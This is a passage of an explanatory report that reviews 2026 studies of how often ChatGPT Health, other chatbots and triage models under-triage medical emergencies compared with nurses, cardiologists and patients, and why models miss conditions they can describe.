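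News reports and expert comments often treated the 52% as a general miss rate, as in the Medical Economics headline *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). In Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?*, a researcher not involved in the study put the chance that the tool would dismiss respiratory failure or ketoacidosis at "50/50". The rates for the two conditions were far apart, and all 33 under-triaged responses still told the patient to see a doctor within two days. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, wrote that the tool systematically under-triaged emergencies, but did not mention the four emergencies it always triaged correctly.

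### Noticing the danger, then discounting it

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours, despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, blood oxygen is 93% to 94%, the fastest breath out is 62% of the patient's best, and blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. People having an asthma attack breathe fast, which normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

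The patient with ketoacidosis is 23, has type 1 diabetes, and is thirsty and slightly sick. All five errors came in the version with laboratory results, which showed high blood sugar, raised ketones and acidic blood. The tool identified early or mild ketoacidosis but treated the patient's normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring. Even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency, because it can worsen quickly. When given only the symptoms, the tool sent the patient to the emergency department every time.

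The tool's own confidence ratings would not have exposed these errors. Its confidence averaged 76% when the triage level was wrong and 79% when it was right, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that confidence did not predict accuracy among responses to the same case.

The researchers suggest that the tool recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness will develop. Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, made the same point in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The explanation is plausible, but two stories are too few to establish it. The urgency of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case also depends on how the illness will develop, and the tool made no errors on it.

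### Six other models, three ways of answering

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the result came from the format of the test. The original prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. People don't usually write to a chatbot like this.

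The researchers gave all 60 original cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using only the variant with a white man and no added remark or obstacle. Each model received the cases in three formats. In the first, it received the original prompt word for word. In the free-text format, it received the same facts rewritten as a patient might put them, and answered in ordinary prose. Two language models then assigned each answer to one of the four levels. In the forced-letter format, the model received the rewritten message but had to reply with one letter. A physician compared the rewrites with the originals, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

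The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency cases, alongside the original results for ChatGPT Health. A range means the two judges disagreed.

| Case | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, free text | Six models, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
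| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Across all 60 cases, the format made little difference to accuracy. The six models scored 82% with the original prompt, 79% in free text and 84% with a forced letter. ChatGPT Health had scored 80% on the same cases. Again, the average doesn't show the large changes in how the models handled emergencies.

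Free text looked better in a separate experiment by the same group, which used an asthma case that language models had written under a physician's direction. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in 10 of 75 responses when they had to choose a letter, but in all 75 when they answered freely. Two Claude models always recommended it in both formats. In an early version of the paper, the group concluded from such results that natural conversation rescues triage performance. They no longer make that general claim, because the original cases showed the opposite.

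### How should conditional advice be scored?

The 50% figure for free text depends on how the judges scored advice to get care the same day. The scale has no level for that advice, so a judge had to choose between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The judges put every answer they marked as under-triage in the second level, although the models had typically recommended same-day care.

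Many answers also contained conditions. In the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the models told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones now, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or there was no way to check them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so many of these answers counted as under-triage.

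That seems too harsh. The other version of the case includes the laboratory results, so it shows roughly what the patient would find: a blood sugar of 320 mg/dL, more than three times the normal level, and raised ketones. A patient who followed the instructions would therefore go to hospital at once, and so would a patient without a meter.

A fairer method would apply each answer's conditions to the facts of the case and score where the patient would end up. This would credit the ketoacidosis advice but still penalise an answer that told the asthma patient to go to hospital only if speaking became difficult, because that warning might come too late.

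The method assumes that people read and follow every condition, but a frightened patient may remember only "be seen today" and book an evening appointment. Conditions are also unnecessary when the program already has the facts. For example, a model given high ketone results should simply send the patient to hospital.

The free-text answers to the asthma case are harder to defend. They typically advised care within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. If the original physicians were right that this patient needed an emergency department immediately, following that advice would still delay care, though by much less than the score implies.

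Conditional answers are common enough to affect any test of this kind. By a keyword count, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the 720 free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the model had not been told, and 37% asked the patient a question. Neither study let the patient reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore propose a test with the patient's answers written in advance, so that a model can ask questions before choosing a triage level.

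### Was the asthma case really an emergency?

The physician who checked the replication did not think the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. If that is right, most of the 33 errors behind the headline figure should not count, because 28 of them involved asthma.

The evidence for this objection is limited. It comes from one physician, who is also an author of the replication, whereas three physicians using guidelines chose the original level. The objection is much stronger for the symptoms-only version of the case. The other version includes raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and a weak breath out, which together suggest that the patient's breathing may soon fail. The symptoms-only version removes all of these findings but keeps the same correct answer, even though a patient who can talk and has had some relief from an inhaler might reasonably start with a same-day visit.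 Excluding only this version gives the 38% in the earlier table.

The same physician also reviewed a sample of 24 free-text answers that the researchers had weighted towards difficult cases. Of the 23 answers with a usable rating, the physician rated 20 as safe. In a second review, of 15 disputed answers, the physician's preferred triage level was within the study's accepted range for only six. Some answers counted as model errors in a triage test therefore reflect disagreement between doctors. But one reviewer cannot show which doctors are right, and the sample is too small and unusual to show that the models are safe.

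### What the format does not explain

The replication does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health itself. On the asthma case with test results, the tool under-triaged in 13 of 16 responses, while the six other models made no errors in 12 attempts with the same prompt, so the prompt alone cannot explain the failure. A more likely explanation is the model behind the product, a version of GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than most of the models in the replication. GPT-5-mini also under-triaged far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in tests by Linzmayer and colleagues.

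This comparison is imperfect because the six models were tested on only one of the 16 variants. On that variant, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency cases (25%), not far from the other models' 17%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product itself because it was not available in Australia. They also acknowledge that the models answered separately in each format, so a model may have given different advice when it had to choose a letter. Their results show that the format changes the score, but not whether this is because the advice changed or because the same advice was scored differently.

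### Friends' opinions and crisis banners

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether other people's opinions changed the tool's advice, using remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In the borderline scenarios, adding a remark raised the share of responses that moved to a different triage level from 3.3% to 13.3%. According to the abstract, most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the count was 21 of 40, and a few of those shifts happened without any remark. Nearly all the shifted responses stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

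Such remarks do not explain the headline figure. Among the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, the tool under-triaged in 13.4% of its responses with a remark and 17.9% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Race and sex had no significant effect either, although the study was too small to rule out a meaningful effect.

Other models may be more easily swayed by a relative's reassurance. In the replication, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all eight variants without a reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight with one. GPT-5.2 sent the patient there in all 16. One product's test results are therefore weak evidence of how another will respond to such remarks.

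The study found a separate problem with ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to an American suicide helpline. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which don't measure suicide risk. Across seven scenarios with two versions each, the banner appeared at least once for only four of the 14 versions.

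ChatGPT Health's alert banner was clearly unreliable, but the data are too thin to show that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", as Nadkarni described them in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when they had a method in mind and 23 of 96 when they did not, and each count comes from a single scenario. These counts do not depend on how prose is scored, because they record only whether the banner appeared.

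### Pulmonary embolism and heart attacks

Neither pulmonary embolism nor acute coronary syndrome contributed to the 52%. The study had no scenario about pulmonary embolism. The closest was a swollen calf after a long flight, which suggested a clot in the leg. For that scenario, the physicians accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

One scenario involved new chest pain on exertion, which could have been stable angina or an acute coronary syndrome. The study's physicians decided that the correct advice was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The supplementary tables imply that ChatGPT Health gave that advice in 30 of 32 responses and chose the emergency department in the other two, which the study scored as over-triage. An emergency doctor who thinks of the worst case first might want an ECG and a troponin test the same day. By that standard,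 only the two emergency department responses would be correct, and the other 30 would be under-triage.

The only emergency with chest pain was a textbook aortic dissection, in which a sudden tearing pain spreads to the back. The tool's perfect score on that case doesn't show how it would triage the woman from the earlier example, who has a sharp pain, a recent knee operation and a swollen calf. Fraile Navarro and colleagues included pulmonary embolism and a possible acute coronary syndrome in their own 17 scenarios, but they published no separate results for either.

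The study shows that a consumer tool can identify a dangerous condition, explain the warning signs and still recommend waiting. Estimating how often this happens would take a much larger set of emergencies.

### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The replication supports part of this complaint, since it shows that a test's wording and format can greatly change the result. It does not show that ChatGPT Health does better in real conversations, which neither group tested.

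Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real use would probably be no safer, because patients leave out facts that the written cases supplied. In a trial that Ranji describes, the accuracy of chatbots' advice fell sharply when members of the public entered the symptoms themselves. But a tool that asks good questions could recover some of those facts. It is unknown which effect is larger for ChatGPT Health.

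The product has also changed. OpenAI has since announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* Mount Sinai's researchers plan to test updated versions, but no later independent triage test of the product appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged only 4 of 50 high-risk responses, but testing a newer general model is not a substitute for testing the health product. The most useful next test would give the current product the same asthma case, let it ask questions, and record whether the patient ends up in hospital in time.

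## How often do AI systems miss emergencies, compared with clinicians and patients?

In three 2026 studies that tested AI systems and clinicians on the same hospital patients, the best system missed fewer emergencies than the clinicians did. In all three, though, hospital staff had already questioned the patients and recorded the answers. In recent tests that did not include clinicians for comparison, chatbots working from patients' own questions missed between 8% and 58% of emergencies.

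### Symptom checkers from 2015 to 2020

Researchers have audited public symptom checkers since at least 2015, mostly by entering written cases and checking the advice. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, 2022) reviews the results. In a comparison of 12 programs, an average of 51% of triage decisions were correct, with individual programs ranging from 22% to 72%. A 2020 follow-up found that symptom checkers missed 40% of emergencies. Their errors had also shifted toward under-triage, from 2.8 over-triage errors for every under-triage error in 2015 to 1.1 in 2020.

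These rates are out of date. Infermedica released 29 new versions of Symptomate's medical content between a 2019 comparison and 2024, according to *The potential of virtual triage AI to improve early detection*. A 2023 emergency-department comparison of Ada, WebMD, ChatGPT and physicians is also out of date, because OpenAI has since replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times.

### Chatbots and patients' questions

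The most recent test of consumer chatbots, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing problems to the web versions of ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026. Public patient inquiries supplied 100 of the questions, and an expert panel wrote the other 50. The panel set the correct urgency before the test, and 50 of the 150 questions called for emergency care. Two respiratory physicians then scored the answers without knowing which model had written them.

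ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all questions and 8% of emergencies, compared with 9.3% and 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% and 22% for Grok 4.1. Five of Grok's 11 under-triaged emergencies were severe errors, such as advising routine care, versus one of ChatGPT's four. Over-triage was similar for all three models, at 5.3% to 7.3%, so ChatGPT did not achieve its lower miss rate by sending more people to hospital.

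The published counts for emergencies do not add up, and the true failure rates may be higher. No answer can over-triage an emergency on this scale, because the correct answer is already the most urgent level, so every answer must be acceptable, too low, or lacking a recommendation. For ChatGPT, 42 of the 50 answers were acceptable and four were too low, so the other four must have lacked a recommendation. But the researchers counted only two such answers across all 150 questions. The counts for Gemini and Grok have similar gaps. If all unacceptable answers count as failures, the rates are 16%, 28% and 38%, nearly double the published ones.

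Even without this problem, 50 emergencies are too few for precise estimates. Four misses in 50 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 3% to 19%. The researchers also asked each question twice, in separate conversations. Grok's advice changed drastically for eight of the 150 questions, for example from emergency care to home care, while ChatGPT's did so for two. Asking each question only once would not detect these changes.

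Reviewers scored only the advice that fitted the symptoms in the question, which avoided one fault of the ChatGPT Health replication. The models still received no further information, because the researchers kept the first answer even if it included a request for more.

Miss rates were much higher in Zhou and Li's test using online patient messages. The four leading language models missed 35% to 58% of the 26 emergencies, though never by more than one triage level. With so few emergencies, the true rate of misses by more than one level could still be as high as 11%.

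The result is hard to apply to current chatbots because the models were small or old and the answers counted as correct are open to doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an urgency level for each message, and the two researchers changed 38% of those levels. Even when two models gave the same rating, that a message needed review within 24 to 48 hours, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

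### Tests built from emergency-department records

Hospital records provide more realistic cases, but many tests based on them use the urgency level recorded at triage as the correct answer. These tests cannot show that a model is better than the triage staff, because any disagreement counts as the model's error.

The *ELICITED* benchmark by Zhu and colleagues has this limitation. They turned 4,041 emergency visits into conversations in which one language model played the triage clinician and another the patient. The simulated patient could reveal only facts from the hospital record, and the researchers hid everything that happened after triage. In the main triage test, each model read the same completed conversations from 1,013 visits and rated each on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

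GPT-5.6 under-triaged 37.3% of the visits and Claude Fable 5 under-triaged 41.3%. These rates cover every urgency level, so they don't measure how often the models missed emergencies. Zhu and colleagues also deliberately included many severe cases, and nearly half of the visits in the full collection were at the top two levels, where there is most room to rate a patient too low. The results show that strong models often assign less urgency than hospital staff did, but they don't show who was right.

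In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues had each model ask the questions itself. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, uncovered the most information, finding 68.0% of the available facts after ten questions, compared with 63.9% for Claude Fable 5. But GLM-4.7-Flash also had the highest under-triage rate on the completed conversations, at 62.1%. A triage chatbot needs to both ask good questions and judge the answers well, and these are evidently different skills.

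Most of the models were at least as confident in their severe errors as in their correct answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their severe errors, so it might be useful to call in a human when either gives a low confidence score.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti et al., 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a Greek university hospital. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the doctors who had done the triage ranged from 0.176 for GPT-5 Instant to 0.467 for DeepSeek v3.1. On average, the models chose more urgent levels than the doctors did.

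That average caution did not extend to every decision. When asked which patients needed admission, GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of those whom the doctors had chosen to admit. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75%, but it was poor at identifying patients for the shock room, which treats the most unstable patients, and often sent them to internal medicine instead.

### Nurses and AI on the same patients

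A fair comparison assesses the nurse and the model on the same patients, against a reference standard independent of both. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong, 2026) comes close to this at a Hong Kong hospital. Its system uses DeepSeek-V3, a general language model. Before choosing an urgency level, the system looks up the relevant part of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar cases from 3,000 other visits to the same hospital.

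Of 226 patients with follow-up data, 130 had a serious illness, judged by what happened to them after triage. The system missed six of them (4.6%), and the nurses who originally saw them missed 13 (10.0%). The system's specificity was about the same as the nurses', so it did not miss fewer cases simply by flagging more patients who were not seriously ill. The difference in missed cases is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but it amounts to seven patients at one hospital.

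The lookup step seems to matter a great deal. The same language model over-triaged 28.8% of patients without it and 12.7% with it, as judged by senior nurses. On Wong's weighted harm score, where lower is better, the model scored 20.3 per 100 patients without lookup, about the same as the nurses' 19.5, and 13.7 with it. A hospital that installed an ordinary chatbot without lookup probably would not get the better result.

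The gap was far larger in Istanbul. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared nurses, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 on 1,505 children who came to an emergency department in spring 2025. Paediatricians who examined the children soon after arrival, without seeing the nurses' ratings, set the correct triage level. They judged 129 children critically ill.

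| | Critical children missed | All children over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81 (62.8%) | 12.4% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 22 (17.1%) | 9.1% |
| Grok 3 | 3 (2.3%) | 36.3% |

ChatGPT 4o did better than the nurses on both measures. Grok 3 missed almost no critical children, but nearly two thirds of the children it rated as critical were not. Both models are now old.

Most of the misses behind the nurses' 62.8% miss rate were small. Nurses were wrong by two or more levels for only 27 children in the whole study, so they placed at least 54 of the 81 missed children just one level too low. The paediatricians had advantages, including more time with each child, and nobody checked how often they would have agreed with each other. The researchers dropped cases in which a model gave an unclear answer, which probably makes the models look slightly better than they were.

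Nurses recognised 59.5% of the critical cases among children with a chronic illness, compared with 28.3% among the others. A known illness may have prompted them to look more closely. If so, a model that flags children without a chronic illness for a second look would help most with the cases nurses are more likely to miss.

The nurses in Hong Kong missed 10.0% of serious cases, and those in Istanbul missed 62.8%. Some of that gap reflects different definitions and patients, but with rates this far apart, a claim that software is "better than nurses" means very little without details of the comparison.

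### Heart attacks and pulmonary embolism

The largest of the three same-patient studies concerns acute coronary syndrome. In *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a specialised model, TriageMaster-70B, that uses the patient's history and vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, but no ECG or troponin result. They tested it on the records of 16,428 people who came to four Chinese emergency departments with chest pain. The reference standard was the final diagnosis, which cardiologists made using the test results that the model was not given.

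Of these patients, 5,210 had an acute coronary syndrome. The model missed 4.7% of them, while a panel of 20 cardiologists who read the same limited information missed 9.0%, a difference of more than 200 patients. The model also wrongly flagged about 12% of the patients without the condition, compared with about 16% for the cardiologists. These false-alarm rates were calculated from the published accuracy and sensitivity.

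By the same calculation, about 2.4% of the patients whom the model cleared had an acute coronary syndrome. This is slightly above the 1% to 2% risk that emergency doctors commonly accept when they discharge patients, though their target counts cardiac events over the next 30 days. A smaller test on 512 new patients gave similar results, with a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 92.3%.

The study is good evidence that a written history contains more information about heart disease than cardiologists extract from it. It is weaker evidence that the model would work elsewhere, because the developers trained it on records from the same four hospitals and it may have learned local habits of note-taking. Doctors had also entered the histories, and a doctor who suspects a heart attack asks about sweating and arm pain, which a member of the public may not mention.

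The cardiologists also had to work without the ECG and troponin tests they would normally use. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that clinicians miss only 1.5% of heart attacks in practice, when they have those tests. That figure is not directly comparable with the 9.0% for acute coronary syndrome, which also includes unstable angina, a harder diagnosis. Still, the gap suggests that access to the tests matters more than the choice between a cardiologist and a model, so triage software helps patients with chest pain most by getting them tested.

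Wang and colleagues also report that their model, TriageMaster, was more accurate than ChatGPT (90.5% vs. 84.9%). This result is weak evidence about current chatbots. The paper describes the ChatGPT version as one from October 2023 in one place and as o1, a later model, in another.

None of these studies gives a separate miss rate for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The respiratory study classified advice that could delay treatment for an embolism as a major safety error, but it did not report how many such errors occurred. The closest evidence comes from *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, in which even the two best-scoring models missed about a quarter or more of time-critical diagnoses, a group that included embolism. These studies therefore do not support a developer's claim that a chatbot rarely misses pulmonary embolism.

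### How often clinicians miss emergencies in practice

Telephone triage is the closest human equivalent of a chatbot, since neither can examine the patient. A systematic review that Nguyen cites judged telephone triage outside office hours safe for 97% of all callers and 89% of those with urgent problems, but for only 46% in studies of high-risk groups. In other studies, telephone triage staff underestimated the urgency for 10% to 19% of callers. Nguyen's co-authors all worked for or had ties to companies that make triage software. Such companies benefit if human triage looks unreliable, but these figures come from other researchers.

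Emergency-department nurses can see the patient and take measurements, but they also make many errors. Nguyen reports under-triage rates of 5% to 23%. In one American study, nurses chose the right urgency for only 54% of heart attack patients.

That result is compatible with the estimate that clinicians miss 1.5% of heart attacks, because triage is only the first check in a hospital. A patient the nurse rates as less urgent than they are waits longer, but usually still gets an ECG and sees a doctor. Someone a chatbot advises to stay at home may not get a second check. A chatbot's misses could therefore do more harm than a nurse's, even if their miss rates were the same.

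Zhu and colleagues cite the largest human baseline, a study of more than five million American emergency visits in which staff under-triaged 3.3% and over-triaged about 29%. The 3.3% is not directly comparable with the 37.3% for GPT-5.6, because it is a share of all visits, most of which were not emergencies. If a tenth of the visits were emergencies and all the under-triage occurred among them, staff would have under-triaged 33% of emergencies.

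### What patients had planned to do

People at home with chest pain often rely on their own judgement if they don't use a chatbot. Infermedica's study of Symptomate users is one of the few attempts to measure that judgement. It covers 12,101 interviews in which users said what they planned to do before the program named one of five dangerous conditions.

| Condition named by the program | Planned no professional care | Planned care short of an emergency department, or none | Planned emergency care |
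|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 36.5% | 53.0% | 18.0% |
| Heart attack | 32.3% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| All five conditions | 38.5% | 61.5% | 7.8% |

The second column includes the people in the first. The remaining 30.7% of all users were unsure or had no plan. If everyone the program flagged needed emergency care, at least 61.5% of them were planning to seek too little care.

That condition is very unlikely to hold. Without follow-up, nobody can count the false alarms, but the users' ages suggest that there were many. The program named a heart attack, a stroke or a pulmonary embolism in 3,498 of the interviews, but only 1,813 of all 12,101 users were 45 or older. At least 1,685 of those alerts (48%) therefore concerned people under 45, among whom these conditions are uncommon. A 25-year-old having a panic attack, for example, would have been right to plan to stay at home.

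Infermedica adjusted for false alarms using its 13% estimate of unnecessary referrals, which reduced the 38.5% to 33.5%. This doesn't solve the problem, because it removes false alarms from the number of people who planned no care but leaves them in the total. The 13% also comes from the company's own earlier analyses, and the age figures suggest it is too low for these conditions.

The study cannot show that Symptomate is safer than its users' own judgement, because it includes only cases that the program flagged. If the program mistook a user's heart attack for heartburn, but the user had already decided to call an ambulance, the study would not include the case. People with the worst symptoms probably never opened the app. The study also recorded what users intended to do rather than what they did, and someone who plans to wait may change their mind an hour later. Too few users answered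 a question about their plans after the interview to show whether the advice had any effect.

Even with these weaknesses, the study usefully points out that many symptom checker users have no firm plan to seek urgent help, so correct advice could change what they do. Software that misses some emergencies could still help these users overall, provided it does not reassure too many people who would otherwise have gone to hospital.

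### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The table shows the main results. A dash means the study gives no comparable figure. Over-triage is a share of all cases in a study, except for acute coronary syndrome, where it is the share of patients without the condition whom the reader flagged.

| System or person | Cases | Reference standard | Emergencies missed | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 emergency questions about breathing | Expert panel | 8% | 5.3% |
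| Gemini 3.5 Flash | The same 50 | Expert panel | 16% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | The same 50 | Expert panel | 22% | 7.3% |
| Four small or older models | 26 emergencies in online messages | Two researchers | 35–58% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 1,013 simulated emergency visits | Urgency recorded at triage | 37.3% (all levels) | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same 1,013 | Urgency recorded at triage | 41.3% (all levels) | – |
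| DeepSeek-V3 with lookup | 130 seriously ill patients, Hong Kong | Later outcome | 4.6% | 12.7% (judged by senior nurses) |
| Nurses | The same 130 | Later outcome | 10.0% | – |
| ChatGPT 4o | 129 critically ill children, Istanbul | Paediatricians | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| Grok 3 | The same 129 | Paediatricians | 2.3% | 36.3% |
| Nurses | The same 129 | Paediatricians | 62.8% | 12.4% |
| TriageMaster-70B | 5,210 patients with acute coronary syndrome | Final diagnosis | 4.7% | about 12% |
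| Cardiologists, without tests | The same 5,210 | Final diagnosis | 9.0% | about 16% |
| Symptomate users' own plans | 12,101 people the program flagged | The program itself | At least 61.5% | – |

Only rows based on the same cases can be fairly compared. For example, ChatGPT-5.5's 8% and the Hong Kong nurses' 10.0% are not evidence that the chatbot is safer, because the chatbot answered tidy written questions, while the nurses worked in a busy department with patients whose illness might not yet have been obvious.

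Averaging the studies' miss rates would combine different kinds of error. In the respiratory study, a miss could mean advising a same-day appointment instead of an ambulance. In the study of online messages, it meant a wait of a day or two. For TriageMaster, it meant not suspecting heart disease. The studies also defined emergencies differently. In Hong Kong, 58% of the patients with follow-up counted as seriously ill, compared with 9% of the children in Istanbul.

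Pooling the patients instead would be no better. Without the simulated visits and the Symptomate users, the table covers 5,545 emergencies, and 94% of them are acute coronary syndromes at four Chinese hospitals, so the pooled miss rate would mostly reflect TriageMaster's result. Adding the 52% for ChatGPT Health, which came from two patients' stories, would make the pooled rate even harder to interpret.

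The lowest miss rates mostly come from systems that read notes or measurements taken by hospital staff. These results support using AI as a second reader that alerts a nurse to a patient who may be sicker than they look. They are much weaker evidence of how AI performs when people type their symptoms at home, and chatbots did far worse in a randomised study in which members of the public described the symptoms.

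There is even less research on ordinary general practice. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, 2026) discusses a review of 22 studies of AI triage, none of which tested it on real patients in routine general practice. Nineteen used real patient data from hospitals, and the three set in primary care used written cases or interviews. In England, patients submitted 8.3 million online consultation requests to general practices in October 2025, about three times as many as two years earlier. Not all of these services use AI, and the published studies do not measure how many emergencies are missed by those that do.

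## Why do systems miss conditions they know about?

A language model can describe a subarachnoid haemorrhage accurately and still advise a patient who is having one to rest at home. Few such misses are due to a lack of medical knowledge. When given a full history, the best models in two 2026 studies listed a correct condition in more than 97% of cases. They did much worse when the history was incomplete or when ordinary people had to provide it.

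### Missing facts

In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) measured how two language models perform as a patient's history becomes less complete. They generated 1,000 conversations between a doctor and a patient with headache or facial pain, divided evenly among 33 diagnoses. The doctor asked about 40 clinical features in the most complete transcripts and only eight in the least complete. A language model wrote the patients' answers from a fixed set of facts. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini then read each transcript, listed possible diagnoses, and decided which tests the patient needed and how soon they needed care.

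The models could recommend each brain scan or lumbar puncture (a test of the fluid around the spinal cord), advise against it, or answer that it was too early to decide. The table shows how often they answered that it was too early. It also shows how often they gave unsafe advice, meaning self-care or a routine appointment in one to six months, in emergencies such as subarachnoid haemorrhage and meningitis.

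| | Full history | A fifth of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: too early to decide on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5-mini: too early to decide on a test | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2: unsafe advice in emergencies | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5-mini: unsafe advice in emergencies | 9.3% | 54.8% |

GPT-5.2 listed an average of 5.3 diagnoses whether it had a full history or only a fifth of one. It always listed migraine for patients who had it, even when the transcript covered only eight features. With so few facts, it listed subarachnoid haemorrhage and meningitis for at most half of the patients with each condition. Auger and Scott conclude that the models treat missing evidence of a disease as evidence that the disease is absent. If nobody has asked whether the headache began suddenly, the remaining facts may fit migraine well, and migraine is far more common than subarachnoid haemorrhage.

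The figures for tests are good evidence of overconfidence, because the models could decline to decide and rarely did. The figures for emergencies are harder to interpret, because the models had to choose a level of care without asking questions, and Auger and Scott report no results for doctors who faced the same choice. A doctor given only eight facts might also have missed many emergencies.

The abstract reports that the models advised against a lumbar puncture in 100% of subarachnoid haemorrhages when histories were incomplete, but this figure rests on at most two or three cases per model. The published percentages imply only 16 relevant cases across all histories, and GPT-5.2 advised against the test in two of them and GPT-5-mini in three. In some of these cases, the model had listed subarachnoid haemorrhage as a possibility and still advised against the test.

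Unlike the models in this study, a chatbot can ask questions, but it may not ask the decisive one. In the simulated triage interviews of Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 had uncovered 53.7% of the available facts about medical history and medicines after ten questions, and Claude Fable 5 had uncovered 50.6%. Many of the other facts may not have mattered, since triage doesn't require knowing every medicine a patient takes, but missing a fact such as an earlier blood clot could change the advice.

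### What gets lost in conversation

The simulated patients in the headache study answered whatever the doctor asked, but real people choose what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios to act out. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to pulmonary embolism and subarachnoid haemorrhage. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

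The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The transcripts show that information was lost at two points.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
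| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss, about 26 percentage points on average, occurred because the models did not get all the relevant information or misread it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the participant never added more.

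The second loss was larger, at least 34 points, and came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct, so they did barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. A model has not helped much if it names a haemorrhage alongside two harmless conditions and the user cannot tell which one matters.

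A single fact can change the advice a system gives. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to seek emergency care after they added that the headache had come on suddenly, but advised the other to lie down in a dark room. The second answer was dangerous even without that added fact, because those three symptoms together can mean meningitis.

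The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition and was also more likely to name a dangerous one. Participants chose the right level of care only 43% of the time overall, with no significant difference between the groups. All groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

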